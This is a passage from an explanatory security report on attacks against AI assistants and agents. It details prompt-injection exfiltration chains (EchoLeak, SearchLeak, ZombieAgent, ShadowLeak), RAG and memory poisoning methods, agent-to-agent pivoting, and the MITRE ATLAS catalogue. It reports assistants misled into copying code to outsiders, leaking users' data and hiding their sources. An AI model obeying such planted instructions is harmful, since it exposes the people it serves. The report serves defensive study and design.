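The login process can also contain a confused deputy. Some MCP servers are proxies that connect many clients to one outside service under a single identity. When an employee first approves the proxy, the service may store a cookie in their browser so that they don't have to give approval again. An attacker can then register their own client with the proxy and send the employee a link. If the employee clicks it, the service detects the cookie and skips the approval page, and the proxy sends the resulting authorization code to the attacker. To prevent this, the proxy must get each employee's approval for each new client before it contacts the service.

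**Broad scopes.** A token that grants access to all files and databases is convenient because the employee approves it once and never sees another request. It also gives a thief or a misled model access to everything. The MCP project advises servers to start with low-risk read permissions and request others when a task needs them. But under its fallback rule, if a server doesn't name the scopes it needs, the client requests every scope on the server's published list, because a general-purpose client can't know which ones matter. The employee then has to judge the whole list, so the protection depends on server developers keeping it short.

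Giving tokens a short lifetime limits how long a thief can use them. If a token lasts an hour and a thief copies it at a random moment, it remains valid for half an hour on average. A short lifetime doesn't protect against a misled assistant, which uses the token while it is valid, at the right server and within its scope.

### Mandiant's repository test

In a test that Mandiant ran for a client, an AI assistant copied the company's internal code to an outsider's account without breaking any of the rules on its network access. The assistant managed the company's code repositories and the pipelines that build and publish its software. According to Help Net Security, the testers persuaded it that it was taking part in an authorised security test, then gave it an access token for a GitHub repository they controlled. The assistant copied sensitive internal repositories and uploaded them to the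 testers' account, which the rules allowed because the company had approved GitHub as a destination.

The approved list named a domain on which millions of people have accounts, so it allowed traffic to the testers' GitHub account as well as the company's own. The assistant also combined two permissions that were each valid on their own, the company's permission to read the code and the testers' permission to write to their repository. Narrowing the scope of the testers' token would not have stopped the attack.

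Help Net Security doesn't name the model or give the number of attempts, so the test shows that this can happen but not how often. The testers also seem to have talked to the assistant directly, which an outsider may not be able to do. In that respect, the case is more like an attack by an employee than one by email.

The company could have configured the orchestrator to reject any token that arrives in a conversation and to allow uploads only to accounts on a fixed list. The fixed list would also block some legitimate work, such as contributing to another organisation's public project, unless an administrator added the account first. Mandiant's March report recommends monitoring for illogical sequences of tool calls, such as a database query followed immediately by a call to an outside service. Such monitoring would be harder here because this assistant's ordinary job was to copy and upload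 code.

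## Attacks through the model's output

In Mandiant's test, the assistant used a tool to upload the stolen code. An assistant with no such tool can still leak data through the text of its answer, because other software processes that text. A browser displays it and loads any images it refers to, and a database or command line may also receive it. OWASP calls passing a model's output to other software without adequate checks *improper output handling*. A developer who does this is trusting text whose content a stranger's email may have determined.

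### Text that other software interprets

The danger depends on where the output goes, because each program gives special meaning to different characters.

- Browsers. Web pages are written in HTML, which can contain scripts. If the office assistant quotes an email with a script in it, and the chat page inserts the answer unchanged, the script runs with the employee's login.
- Databases. A parameterised query prevents SQL injection through the model's output only when the model supplies a value. If the model writes the whole command, the developer has to restrict what the database account can do.
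- Terminals. Some invisible character sequences move the cursor or overwrite text on the screen. A programmer could then approve a command that differs from the one on display.

ChatGPT can preview HTML that appears in a conversation, and the security company Parameter Labs found a flaw that let the previewed code run in the browser as part of ChatGPT's own website. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), an attacker could publish a malicious conversation through the normal sharing feature and take over the account of a logged-in user who opened it and clicked on the preview.

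Some applications are meant to run the model's output, as when ChatGPT writes a program to analyse a spreadsheet. Developers run such code in a sandbox. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes how a single malicious prompt could leak data from ChatGPT's sandbox. TechRadar's *OpenAI patches flaw allowing silent data leakage from ChatGPT conversations* explains that the data could leave through DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses. A program can put data into the name it looks up, and whoever runs the name server for that domain receives the data, even if the sandbox blocks every ordinary connection. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 20 February 2026, and The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence of malicious use.

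### How an image carries data out

Chat applications usually have the model write in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images. An attacker can use an image to steal data as follows.

1. An injected instruction tells the model to find a secret and include an image in its answer. The image's address consists of the attacker's domain followed by the secret.
2. The chat window converts the Markdown into HTML.
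3. The browser requests the image, as it does for any web page, without waiting for a click.
4. The attacker's server records the requested address, which contains the secret. It doesn't have to return a picture.

The employee sees at most a broken image. Browsers generally accept addresses of 2,000 characters, which is enough for roughly 250 words of stolen text.

A link works the same way, but the user has to click it. *Trust No AI*, a 2024 paper on prompt injection, describes an early example in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. A phishing email could make Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link, as invisible characters. A researcher reported the flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July.

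Data can also leak through channels other than web addresses. Miggo Security hid instructions in a calendar invitation to a user of Google's Gemini. When the user asked about their schedule, Gemini wrote a summary of their private meetings into a new calendar event. In many companies' settings, the attacker could read that event, according to The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026). Microsoft (2025) points out that even a tool call with no useful content can leak one bit if the attacker can observe whether the call took place.

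### Willison's three conditions

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that this kind of theft needs three things at once: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally.

Suppose a newsletter from a stranger tells the office assistant to find the payroll file and put the figures into an image's address. The company can block the theft by removing any one of the conditions:

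- Private data. A separate assistant reads newsletters and has no access to files or other mail. It may obey the instruction, but it has no payroll file to open.
- Untrusted content. The assistant reads only text written by employees, so the newsletter never enters the context window.
- Outside communication. The chat window loads no outside images and displays no links, and the assistant can't search the web, send mail or invite outsiders to meetings. The payroll figures may appear in the answer, but only the employee sees them.

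The condition has to be removed completely. An assistant without access to files still has the employee's messages in its context window, and those may be confidential. A document an employee copied from a supplier's website is untrusted content, and so is the calendar tool's description. Removing one condition also does not prevent other kinds of harm. An assistant with no way to communicate outside could still hide the supplier's urgent email or delete a file.

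Booking a call with the supplier requires all three conditions, since the assistant searches private mail, reads the supplier's text and sends an invitation. The company can't permanently remove one without losing this function, but it can remove one for a particular task. When the assistant summarizes internal documents, for example, the orchestrator could leave out all external mail. Meta's later Rule of Two applies a similar idea to the design of agents.

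Willison notes that vendors have promptly fixed almost all such flaws in their own products, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. They can't do that for a user who combines tools from several makers, because each tool may be safe until another supplies the missing condition for an attack.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider steal data by sending one email. They called it EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Copilot had several checks against such an attack, and Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* how the researchers got past each one.

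1. The email arrived. A classifier looked for prompt injections, on the assumption that instructions to an AI system would look like instructions to an AI system. The researchers wrote theirs as if to the human recipient and never mentioned AI.
2. The employee asked Copilot an ordinary work question, and Copilot retrieved relevant text. The email was long and had sections on common office subjects, so it matched many questions. Copilot put this stranger's text into the same context window as internal files.
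3. Copilot wrote its answer, with the most sensitive information it could find in the address of an image. A filter removed external links and images, but it assumed that they would be in Markdown's usual notation. Markdown has another, which puts the address in a separate place, and the filter missed it. Copilot also normally names its sources, but the email asked the "recipient" not to mention it, for compliance reasons.
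4. The browser displayed the answer. A content security policy, which is a list of domains from which a page may load material, didn't include the attacker's server. The policy assumed that a request to an approved domain would end there. One approved domain belonged to Microsoft Teams and had a service that fetched other web addresses on request, so it passed the stolen data on to the attacker.

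Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't have to install anything. It is less clear what Microsoft changed. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, write that Copilot now removes images and links in the second notation from incoming external content, and that customers can reportedly keep external messages out of some answers. They used only public information and ran no experiments. Removing those images and links would be weak protection by itself, because an email can describe in words the address that the model should write. In a July 2025 post on its defences, Microsoft says that it blocks data theft through images and certain untrusted links, but the post doesn't mention EchoLeak.

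EchoLeak has no known victims. Microsoft reported no exploitation against customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft was in a good position to check, since any stolen data would have passed through its Teams service. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, which is true only in the sense that the product it targeted was in commercial use.

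EchoLeak's novelty is also easy to overstate. Willison (2025) describes it as an extended variant of attacks that researchers had already shown in a dozen products. Ravia's stronger claim is that the victim didn't have to click on anything or direct Copilot to the malicious email. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5.

### SearchLeak, a year later

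In June 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed another way to steal data from the business version of Copilot. Microsoft confirmed the flaw as CVE-2026-42824, rated it critical and fixed it. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) explains each stage of the attack, which differed from EchoLeak in three main ways.

The attacker relied on a link rather than an email's text, and the victim had to click it. The link led to Microsoft's own website and contained a search query, which Copilot treated as instructions. Keeping external mail out of Copilot's context would not have helped, because the attacker's text arrived where the user's request normally goes.

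Copilot also had a better check on its output. It marked the finished answer as plain text, so that the browser would display any HTML instead of acting on it. But Copilot shows an answer while the model is still writing it, so the browser requested the image before the check ran.

The stolen data left through Bing, Microsoft's search engine, whose image search fetches a picture from any address that a user gives it. Bing was on the list of approved domains, and was already there when Ravia published the list the year before. Microsoft wrote in its July 2025 post that it also looks for variants of a reported flaw, but it missed one in this case.

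WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026) found no public evidence that SearchLeak had been exploited when it was disclosed. In August, Varonis disclosed another chain of Copilot flaws, called CoSnitch. Microsoft has also patched these flaws, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*.

### Why an approved domain can leak

Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model does. A list of approved domains is deterministic, but it guarantees only that the browser's first request goes to an approved domain. An attacker can still get data out if that domain forwards requests, as Teams and Bing did, or lets outsiders store data.

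Claude's code sandbox blocked connections to other companies' servers but allowed them to Anthropic's own API. Researchers at Oasis found that an injected prompt could include the attacker's API key and have Claude upload a file of private information to the attacker's Anthropic account. When TechRadar published *Three high-risk AI vulnerabilities discovered in Claude.ai*, Anthropic had fixed the injection flaw and was still working on two others in the attack chain.

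Reddy and Gujral expect a strict content security policy to stop an attack like EchoLeak. This is right only if the list excludes every domain with a forwarding service, which is hard to ensure when a company as large as Microsoft approves whole domains of its own. Approving exact addresses is safer. The application can also load images only through its own server and sign each permitted address:

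signature = MAC(secret key, address).

Here MAC is a message authentication code, a short value that nobody can compute without the key. The model has no access to the key, so it can't produce a valid signature for a new address containing stolen data. The protection fails if the application automatically signs whatever address the model writes.

A model can leak data through the web addresses it opens even if it isn't allowed to alter them. *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes ZombieAgent, an attack that gave ChatGPT one prepared address for each letter and digit and one for a space, and had it spell out the data by opening them in order. With 37 addresses, each request carries up to about 5.2 bits (log₂ 37), and a six-digit login code takes six requests. Preventing this requires blocking the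 attacker's addresses.

### Automatic loading and output encoding

If the chat window doesn't load outside images, an answer can't leak data just by appearing on the screen. This measure is effective and sacrifices little in an office assistant, whose answers rarely need such images. Links can still leak data if someone clicks on them. *Trust No AI* notes that Amazon dealt with this problem in its Q assistant by not displaying links at all. However, this makes it harder for users to open an answer's sources.

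Neither measure affects requests that come from the provider's servers. In ShadowLeak, a 2025 demonstration, a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's research agent put data from the user's inbox into a web address and visit it. The request never passed through the user's browser, so a company monitoring its own computers could have missed it. The provider has to restrict such requests.

Output encoding replaces characters that have special meaning with harmless equivalents. For a web page, it turns the "<" that begins an HTML tag into "&lt;", which the browser displays as an ordinary "<". This reliably prevents scripts in the answer from running if the application does it before anything reaches the page. In SearchLeak, the encoding came too late, after output had reached the page. Protections also need to cover every request. Reprompt, an earlier Varonis attack on the consumer version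 of Copilot, succeeded partly because the checks for leaks applied only to the first request.

Encoding everything would also remove the headings and links that users want. A developer who keeps some formatting should convert the Markdown into a structured document and then delete every image or link that isn't permitted. This filter works whichever notation the model used, so it would have caught the image in EchoLeak. The encoding also has to suit the destination, because text that is harmless in a browser may still be an SQL command.

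Since June 2026, ChatGPT users have been able to turn on Lockdown Mode, which limits outside requests and disables some features. Check Point later found that HTML previews could open a pop-up window to which these limits did not apply and send out a user's chats. In the desktop application, this could happen without the user clicking anything. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September. Lockdown Mode still blocks many ways of sending data out, but every feature that displays or runs output needs the same limits.

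## Attacks through memory, retrieval and other agents

Assistants write some of their output for other agents, or as notes for their own later sessions. A malicious email normally stops affecting the assistant when the session ends, because the orchestrator starts the next session with a new context window. But if the assistant has stored the email's text or a note based on it, a question weeks later can bring it back into the context window. Poisoned training data also lasts, but it takes effect only after a training run, while a false document in a shared folder can affect answers as soon as the search software has indexed it.

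### How a search picks passages

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program called an encoder turns every stored passage into an embedding, a list of numbers. Passages about similar subjects get similar lists. The encoder does the same with the employee's question Q, and a retriever scores each passage T:

S(Q, T) = cos(f(Q), f(T)).

Here f is the encoder, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The retriever puts the k highest-scoring passages into the context window. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. If the question's embedding is (0.8, 0.6), a passage at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, and a passage at (−0.6, 0.8) scores 0.

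The score measures only how closely the passage matches the question, so a false statement about a supplier's bank account can score as high as a true one.

### PoisonedRAG's two conditions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions that a planted passage must meet. The attacker chooses a target question and a false answer. The passage must be among the k passages that the retriever returns for that question (the retrieval condition), and it must lead the model to give the false answer (the generation condition).

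These conditions can conflict, because a copy of the question would score very highly but contain no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built the passage from two pieces of text, P = S + I, where S makes the passage resemble the question and I supports the false answer. An attacker who knows nothing about the encoder can use the question itself as S. Some products use a publicly available encoder, so an attacker may realistically have its parameters and can use them to search for a better S.

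In 2024 experiments, Zou and colleagues planted five passages for each target question in a database of 2,681,468 clean texts. They couldn't read the database, query the language model or access the retriever, but the system still gave the false answer they wanted to 97% of the target questions. The models included GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, so the 97% may not apply to current ones, but a better language model doesn't change which passages the retriever selects.

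Unlike an indirect prompt injection, these passages don't need to contain instructions, so a model trained to ignore commands in outside text may still base its answer on a false claim there. Zou and colleagues also tested paraphrasing and a check for text with unusually high perplexity as defenses, and found both insufficient.

### Five retrieved passages

Suppose an employee asks the office assistant for a supplier's bank account number. Three stored passages give the true number and score 0.82, 0.78 and 0.71. All other honest passages score lower and don't mention the number. An attacker with access to a shared supplier folder uploads passages with a false number, which score 0.91, 0.89 and 0.88. The retriever returns the best five:

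| Passages planted | False number | True number | No number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

If the model believes the majority, the attack works with three planted passages and fails with two. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that PoisonedRAG does depend on such a majority among the retrieved texts. Let h be the number of true passages in the database and m the number of planted ones. If the planted passages rank highest, the attacker needs

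m > min(h, k − m).

Retrieving more passages helps only if enough passages in the database contain the correct information. With k = 20 and ten true passages, the attacker needs 11 planted ones to outnumber them. If only one document contains the account number, two planted passages are enough, however large k is.

However, a model may not follow the majority of the passages it retrieves. The same 2025 paper introduces CorruptRAG, an attack that plants a single passage per question. One passage can outweigh several if it explains why they are wrong, for example by claiming that the supplier has just changed banks. Preferring newer information is usually right, so a developer can't simply train a model not to do it.

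Limiting each source to one passage would reduce the attacker's three passages to one, though an attacker with three supplier accounts could get around the limit. *RevPRAG* (2024) instead looks for signs of poisoning in the model's internal activations, which a company that rents its model through an API usually can't see. The safest solution for bank details is to have the assistant read them from a table that only the accounting department can edit, but that isn't possible for every fact in a large document collection.

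### False records through ordinary questions

An attacker who cannot upload anything may still have an account. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that save past requests along with the reasoning they used. When a new request arrives, the agent retrieves similar records and uses them as worked examples.

The attack makes the agent treat a question about one thing as a question about another. In a hospital, the agent could return patient B's prescription when someone asks for patient A's.

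1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds a false explanation of why the agent should look under patient B.
2. The agent writes a reasoning step that links A to B, then looks up B's data. The designers of such agents often let user feedback decide whether to save a record. Here the attacker is the user and can approve the answer.
3. The attacker asks similar questions with less and less of the explanation. The agent keeps writing the false link because its earlier records now serve as examples. Eventually it saves a normal-looking question together with the false reasoning.
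4. Another user asks about patient A. The agent retrieves the saved record, because the two questions are similar, and repeats the false link.

Dong and colleagues tested this on a shopping agent, a medical records agent and a question-answering agent, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, they stored malicious records 98.2% of the time and got the agents to produce the malicious reasoning 76.8% of the time. A filter that checks only the stored questions would probably miss the attack, because the false statement is in the agent's own reasoning.

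These results depend on one memory serving all users. Dong and colleagues argue that this design is common and cite ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting. That setting is a poor example because it lets OpenAI train on conversations but doesn't put one user's saved memories into another user's conversation. Shared memory is more plausible for a company agent that learns from a whole department.

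If an agent keeps a separate memory for each employee, one employee cannot poison another's memory without taking over an account. However, the agent also cannot use what it learned with one employee to help another. A company could share only records that an administrator has reviewed, but the administrator would have to check the reasoning in each record as well as the question.

### Memory attacks on deployed assistants

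Outsiders can write to an assistant's private memory through text that the assistant reads for its user. In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got ChatGPT to save an instruction from untrusted content. The instruction made ChatGPT send later conversations to his server through image addresses. OpenAI closed that leak. In February 2025, Rehberger planted a false memory in Google's Gemini with a document that told it to save the memory once the user typed a common word such as "yes", so that the request seemed to come from the user.

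Companies have since tried the method for marketing. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites that opened an assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft found such prompts from 31 companies.

This works only if the user clicks the button and the assistant accepts a prompt from a link and saves the memory without an effective check. The user must also later ask about something the memory is relevant to, such as which product to buy. Microsoft counted attempts, so the number of companies doesn't measure how many assistants saved the text or gave biased advice because of it.

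*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four kinds of attack on agents, including poisoned memory, that separate teams published within about ten days in July 2026. Researchers still lack a common way to compare how well assistants resist memory poisoning. Chu, whose literature search ended in April 2026, found no benchmark for attacks that persist from one session to another. A benchmark like AgentDojo checks the result at the end of each task, so it would miss a false note saved to memory that does harm only later.

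The orchestrator can ask the employee for approval before it saves a note, and it can record where the note's content came from. An employee is more likely to recognise a false note if the request shows its exact text and source. The recorded source also lets the company delete every note that came from the malicious email after an attack. Expiry dates limit how long an undetected false note can do harm, but employees then have to repeat their preferences when the notes that store them expire.

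Under a stricter rule, sessions that can send money or files cannot load any notes that an agent wrote after reading outside text. The orchestrator can enforce this without assessing their content. But the office assistant reads outside mail in most sessions, so the rule would exclude many useful notes.

### Why agents trust each other's messages

Suppose the company splits its office assistant into two agents, one that reads mail and one that prepares payments. A stranger's email claims that a supplier has a new bank account. The mail agent summarises the email as a task, "update the supplier's account number", and sends the task to the payments agent.

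The payments agent might have refused the same request in an outside email, but it looks like ordinary work when it comes from the mail agent. The summary has removed the stranger's address and any suspicious wording, and the orchestrator may put the message where the payments agent's legitimate instructions normally go. Training a model to rank instructions by source doesn't help when the system gives it the wrong source. The payments agent becomes a confused deputy, with the mail agent as the intermediary.

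A similar mistake about who sent a command can occur in ordinary software. Constantin describes how Manifold Security exploited a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant started any of nine built-in tasks after a click but didn't check that a person had clicked. Another browser extension could forge the click with six lines of code and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. If the user had turned on "Act without asking", this happened silently. The attacker needed an extension in the victim's browser, but didn't need to get the model to accept a false instruction as genuine.

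### Agent Smith's simulated epidemic

If a compromised agent can pass malicious content to others, the number of victims may grow without further work by the attacker. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated this with up to one million agents. Every agent ran LLaVA-1.5, an open model that reads text and images, and kept an album of recent images.

In each round, the simulation paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair chose an image from its album and asked a question about it. The other answered and added the image to its own album. Gu and colleagues manipulated one image so that agents would select it in almost any conversation and then behave harmfully, and they put it in one agent's album.

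Let c be the share of agents carrying the image. A carrier that asks the question passes the image to a clean partner with probability β, and each carrier loses it with probability γ per round. The spread approximately follows

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc.

β is divided by 2 because only half the agents ask questions in a given round. At first, almost every partner is clean, so each carrier creates about β/2 new carriers per round. If β/2 is greater than γ, the epidemic grows and levels off at c = 1 − 2γ/β. Otherwise it dies out. With β = 0.6 and γ = 0.1, two-thirds of the agents end up as carriers. Raising γ to 0.3 eliminates the image.

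In the simulation of a million agents, nearly all became infected within 27 to 31 rounds. Even assuming perfect transmission and no recovery, the equation gives about 37 rounds to reach 99%, so the exact number of rounds is less reliable than the general pattern. Under the same assumptions, infecting a billion agents would take only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

This result comes from a simulation of identical agents that choose partners at random and always pass on an image. An office's agents usually have a few fixed contacts and may run different models, so an attack that works on one may fail on another. The condition β ≤ 2γ is specific to this simulation, but it suggests that a company can defend its agents by making messages less likely to infect their recipients or by removing malicious content from memory faster. In the simulation, a shorter album removes malicious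 images faster because new images push out old ones sooner. Gu and colleagues left open how to build a practical defence that meets the condition.

### Protocol pivoting

Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security specialist, demonstrated a set of attacks on systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase, Weaviate, Rapid7, the French government's digital service and the US federal government. He calls the method protocol pivoting. The Russian technology site iXBT reported on the attacks in October 2026 in *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*.

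Companies that use MCP often add another protocol, such as Agent2Agent (A2A), so that agents can delegate work to each other. In protocol pivoting, an agent receives a malicious instruction through one protocol and forwards it through another as a normal task. Because the recipient trusts the internal sender, it may carry out a request that it would have rejected if it had come directly from the attacker. Arushi Garg of Adobe and MV Shiva of Google raised a similar concern, calling the boundary between A2A and MCP a blind spot, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

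Some of the attacks led to server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker gets a server to send a request to an address that the attacker can't reach directly. Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, which connects agents to company databases, had an SSRF flaw. *CVE-2026-14540*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), matches the description in the press and lists versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 as affected.

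1. An attacker, or a malicious prompt acting through a model, supplied a specially written path for a web request.
2. The path led to a page that redirected the request to another address.
3. The toolbox followed the redirect without checking whether the new address was inside the company's network.
4. The toolbox's request reached an internal service that outsiders couldn't contact themselves.

OSV's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 8.0 out of 10. Google fixed it with lists of permitted address ranges and a block on unsafe addresses. As with the approved domains that leaked data from Copilot, checking only the first destination was not enough. OSV's *CVE-2026-16481* (2026) describes another flaw in the same toolbox, which let a healthcare tool fetch an unchecked web address and leak credentials. Developers therefore have to apply the address check in every tool that makes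 requests. The Rapid7 flaw was much less severe, at 2.7, and the company fixed it in September.

Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec objects that protocol pivoting is essentially a form of prompt injection. Mohiuddin's *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* instead describes it as lateral movement, in which an intruder moves from one system to another inside a network. His June 2026 draft distinguishes it from the attacks studied in earlier work, which stay within MCP.

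Vervier is right about how the attack begins and why the recipient obeys, since at both points a model treats an attacker's text as a legitimate instruction. The new name is still useful for describing the route, because a team that tests its MCP tools and its A2A messages separately could miss an attack that needs both. But that idea also predates the October report. *Cross-protocol Attack Surface Analysis in Multi-agent AI Systems* (March 2026) had already examined the weaknesses that arise where software translates between agent protocols.

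Neither name describes the Google flaw well. An attacker who could call the toolbox directly didn't need to mislead an agent, and Google could fix the flaw with ordinary code. The missing address check would have been necessary even if the model had resisted every injection.

### Checking messages between agents

Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026) describes a gateway that Google announced in November for traffic over MCP and A2A. It checks each agent's identity against a registry, applies the agent's permissions and blocks outbound connections unless a rule allows them. It also screens requests for prompt injection. These checks make it harder to impersonate an agent or contact an unapproved server. But a genuine agent can still pass on a malicious request, and an injection filter may miss it if the sender has rewritten it to look like normal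 business.

Signed messages have the same limitation. According to AI Central's *Agents At The Door*, the US National Security Agency recommended them in June 2026, along with protection against replay, in which an attacker records a valid message and sends it again. A signature would prove that the mail agent sent the account change, but the agent would sign it whether the request came from an employee or a stranger.

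The payments agent therefore needs a record of who originally made the request. The orchestrator can keep that record attached to the task as agents forward or summarise the text, so that software can check the original requester's permissions before the payments agent acts. If the request came from an email, the check would block the change because the sender lacks authority to make it. This works only if the orchestrator tracks origins correctly, even when one task combines an employee's request with facts from several documents.

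Agents can also exchange fixed fields instead of free text. A supplier's scheduling agent could send only a date, a time and a duration, and ordinary code would reject anything else. This would block a paragraph of instructions, though not a false time. An employee would have to handle any request the fields don't cover, such as one to include an interpreter.

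## The MITRE ATLAS catalogue

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is a public catalogue that gives attacks on AI systems standard names and numbers, so that companies can understand each other's incident reports. Without standard names, two security teams can easily describe the same attack in different words, as researchers have done with "shadowing" and "name collision". The catalogue's publisher, MITRE, is an American non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government.

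The catalogue has four main kinds of entry. A tactic is an adversary's immediate goal, such as stealing passwords. A technique is a way of reaching that goal and may have more specific sub-techniques. A mitigation is a defence, with links to the techniques it counters. A case study describes one attack as a sequence of techniques.

### Origin and relation to ATT&CK

In October 2020, MITRE, Microsoft and several other organisations published the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a table of ways to attack machine learning systems. They modelled it on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of what intruders do in ordinary computer networks, because security analysts already knew its format. MITRE (2021) launched the ATLAS website in June 2021 with 16 tactics, 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies. Fourteen of the tactics came from ATT&CK.

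ATT&CK has a stricter standard of evidence than ATLAS. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations", whereas ATLAS also includes attacks that only researchers have carried out. ATT&CK is also larger. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 version for company networks has 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques and profiles of 178 attacker groups.

The two catalogues overlap. ATT&CK's October version added techniques that involve AI, along with an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. ATLAS has entries for generating deepfakes and malicious commands, where AI is the attacker's tool and not necessarily the target. A company with an office assistant still needs both catalogues. The attackers who published malicious versions of LiteLLM got in with a stolen access token, a familiar method in ordinary network intrusions.

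### The 16 tactics

The July 2026 data file (MITRE, 2026) lists the tactics roughly in the order of an attack, although a real attacker may skip or repeat some. The last column shows how many techniques the file links to each tactic.

| Tactic | What the adversary is trying to do | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gather information to plan an attack | 8 |
| Resource Development | Obtain or build accounts, servers, models and other means | 10 |
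| Initial Access | Get into the system | 7 |
| AI Model Access | Gain some level of access to a model | 4 |
| Execution | Run malicious code or instructions | 6 |
| Persistence | Keep a foothold over time | 9 |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher permissions | 4 |
| Defense Evasion | Avoid detection | 15 |
| Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords | 7 |
| Discovery | Learn about the system from inside | 9 |
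| Lateral Movement | Move from one system to another | 3 |
| Collection | Gather data worth stealing | 4 |
| AI Attack Staging | Prepare an attack on a particular model | 6 |
| Command and Control | Send orders to compromised systems | 4 |
| Exfiltration | Get stolen data out | 6 |
| Impact | Manipulate, interrupt or destroy systems and data | 9 |

The column adds up to 111 because eight of the 101 techniques appear under more than one tactic. AI Agent Tool Invocation, for example, appears under Execution, Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement.

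AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging are the two tactics without an ATT&CK counterpart. An intruder in an ordinary network usually has to break into a machine before doing harm, but an attacker can reach a model through a public API, a product that uses it or the physical surroundings that its sensors record. Researchers used the last route when they misled a Tesla's lane-detection model with stickers on the road.

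AI Attack Staging covers preparation such as training a substitute model for a transfer attack. MITRE notes that attackers can do some of this offline, which makes it hard to prevent. A company that monitors only its own systems won't see the offline work.

The links between the catalogues also need upkeep. In April 2026, ATT&CK split Defense Evasion into Stealth, which kept the old number TA0005, and Defense Impairment, numbered TA0112, as the security company SCYTHE explains. Three months later, ATLAS still had a single Defense Evasion tactic that referred to TA0005. An analyst who follows that reference now finds the techniques for hiding but not those for disabling a defender's tools.

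### An entry, field by field

The entry AML.T0010.005 covers malicious tools for agents, such as a poisoned calendar plug-in. MITRE created it in March 2026 and revised it at the end of July. These are its main fields:

- Identifier. AML marks an ATLAS entry and T a technique. T0010 is AI Supply Chain Compromise, and 005 is its sub-technique AI Agent Tool. Numbers are more stable than names. T0053 was "LLM Plugin Compromise" until MITRE renamed it "AI Agent Tool Invocation" in 2025.
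- Description. An attacker compromises a victim through a tool that the victim connects to an agent. The tool may have a poisoned definition, hidden code or poisoned responses. The entry explains that such tools attract attackers because a compromised agent gives them access through its other tools too. It also cites a report on a malicious MCP server for the email service Postmark, which stole users' emails.
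- Platform. This entry applies only to "Agentic AI". Others may apply to "Predictive AI", "Generative AI" or "Enterprise", and many apply to several.
- ATT&CK reference. This entry has none. Active Scanning (AML.T0006), by comparison, refers to ATT&CK's T1595, since searching a network for exposed services is much the same whether or not they use AI.
- Maturity. MITRE rates the sub-technique "Realized", the highest of three levels.

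ATT&CK can have a relevant technique even when an entry's reference field is empty. It has long had a general technique for supply chain compromise, so a team that already defends against malicious packages has some protection against malicious tools too. A separate part of the ATLAS file links the entry to its tactic, Initial Access.

MITRE added the maturity field in version 5.0.0 of the data. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) define the levels as follows:

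- Feasible. The technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated. It has worked in a demonstration on a realistic AI system, or in an exercise by a red team, a group of testers who play the attacker.
- Realized. A threat actor has used it in a real incident.

ATLAS rates tampering with the hardware supply chain as Feasible, buying expired web domains to poison a dataset (the method that Carlini and colleagues tested) as Demonstrated, and hiding malware in model files as Realized. AI Supply Chain Compromise as a whole is rated Realized because real attackers have used some of its variants, even though the hardware variant is only Feasible, so readers have to check the level of the exact sub-technique.

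### Growth since September 2025

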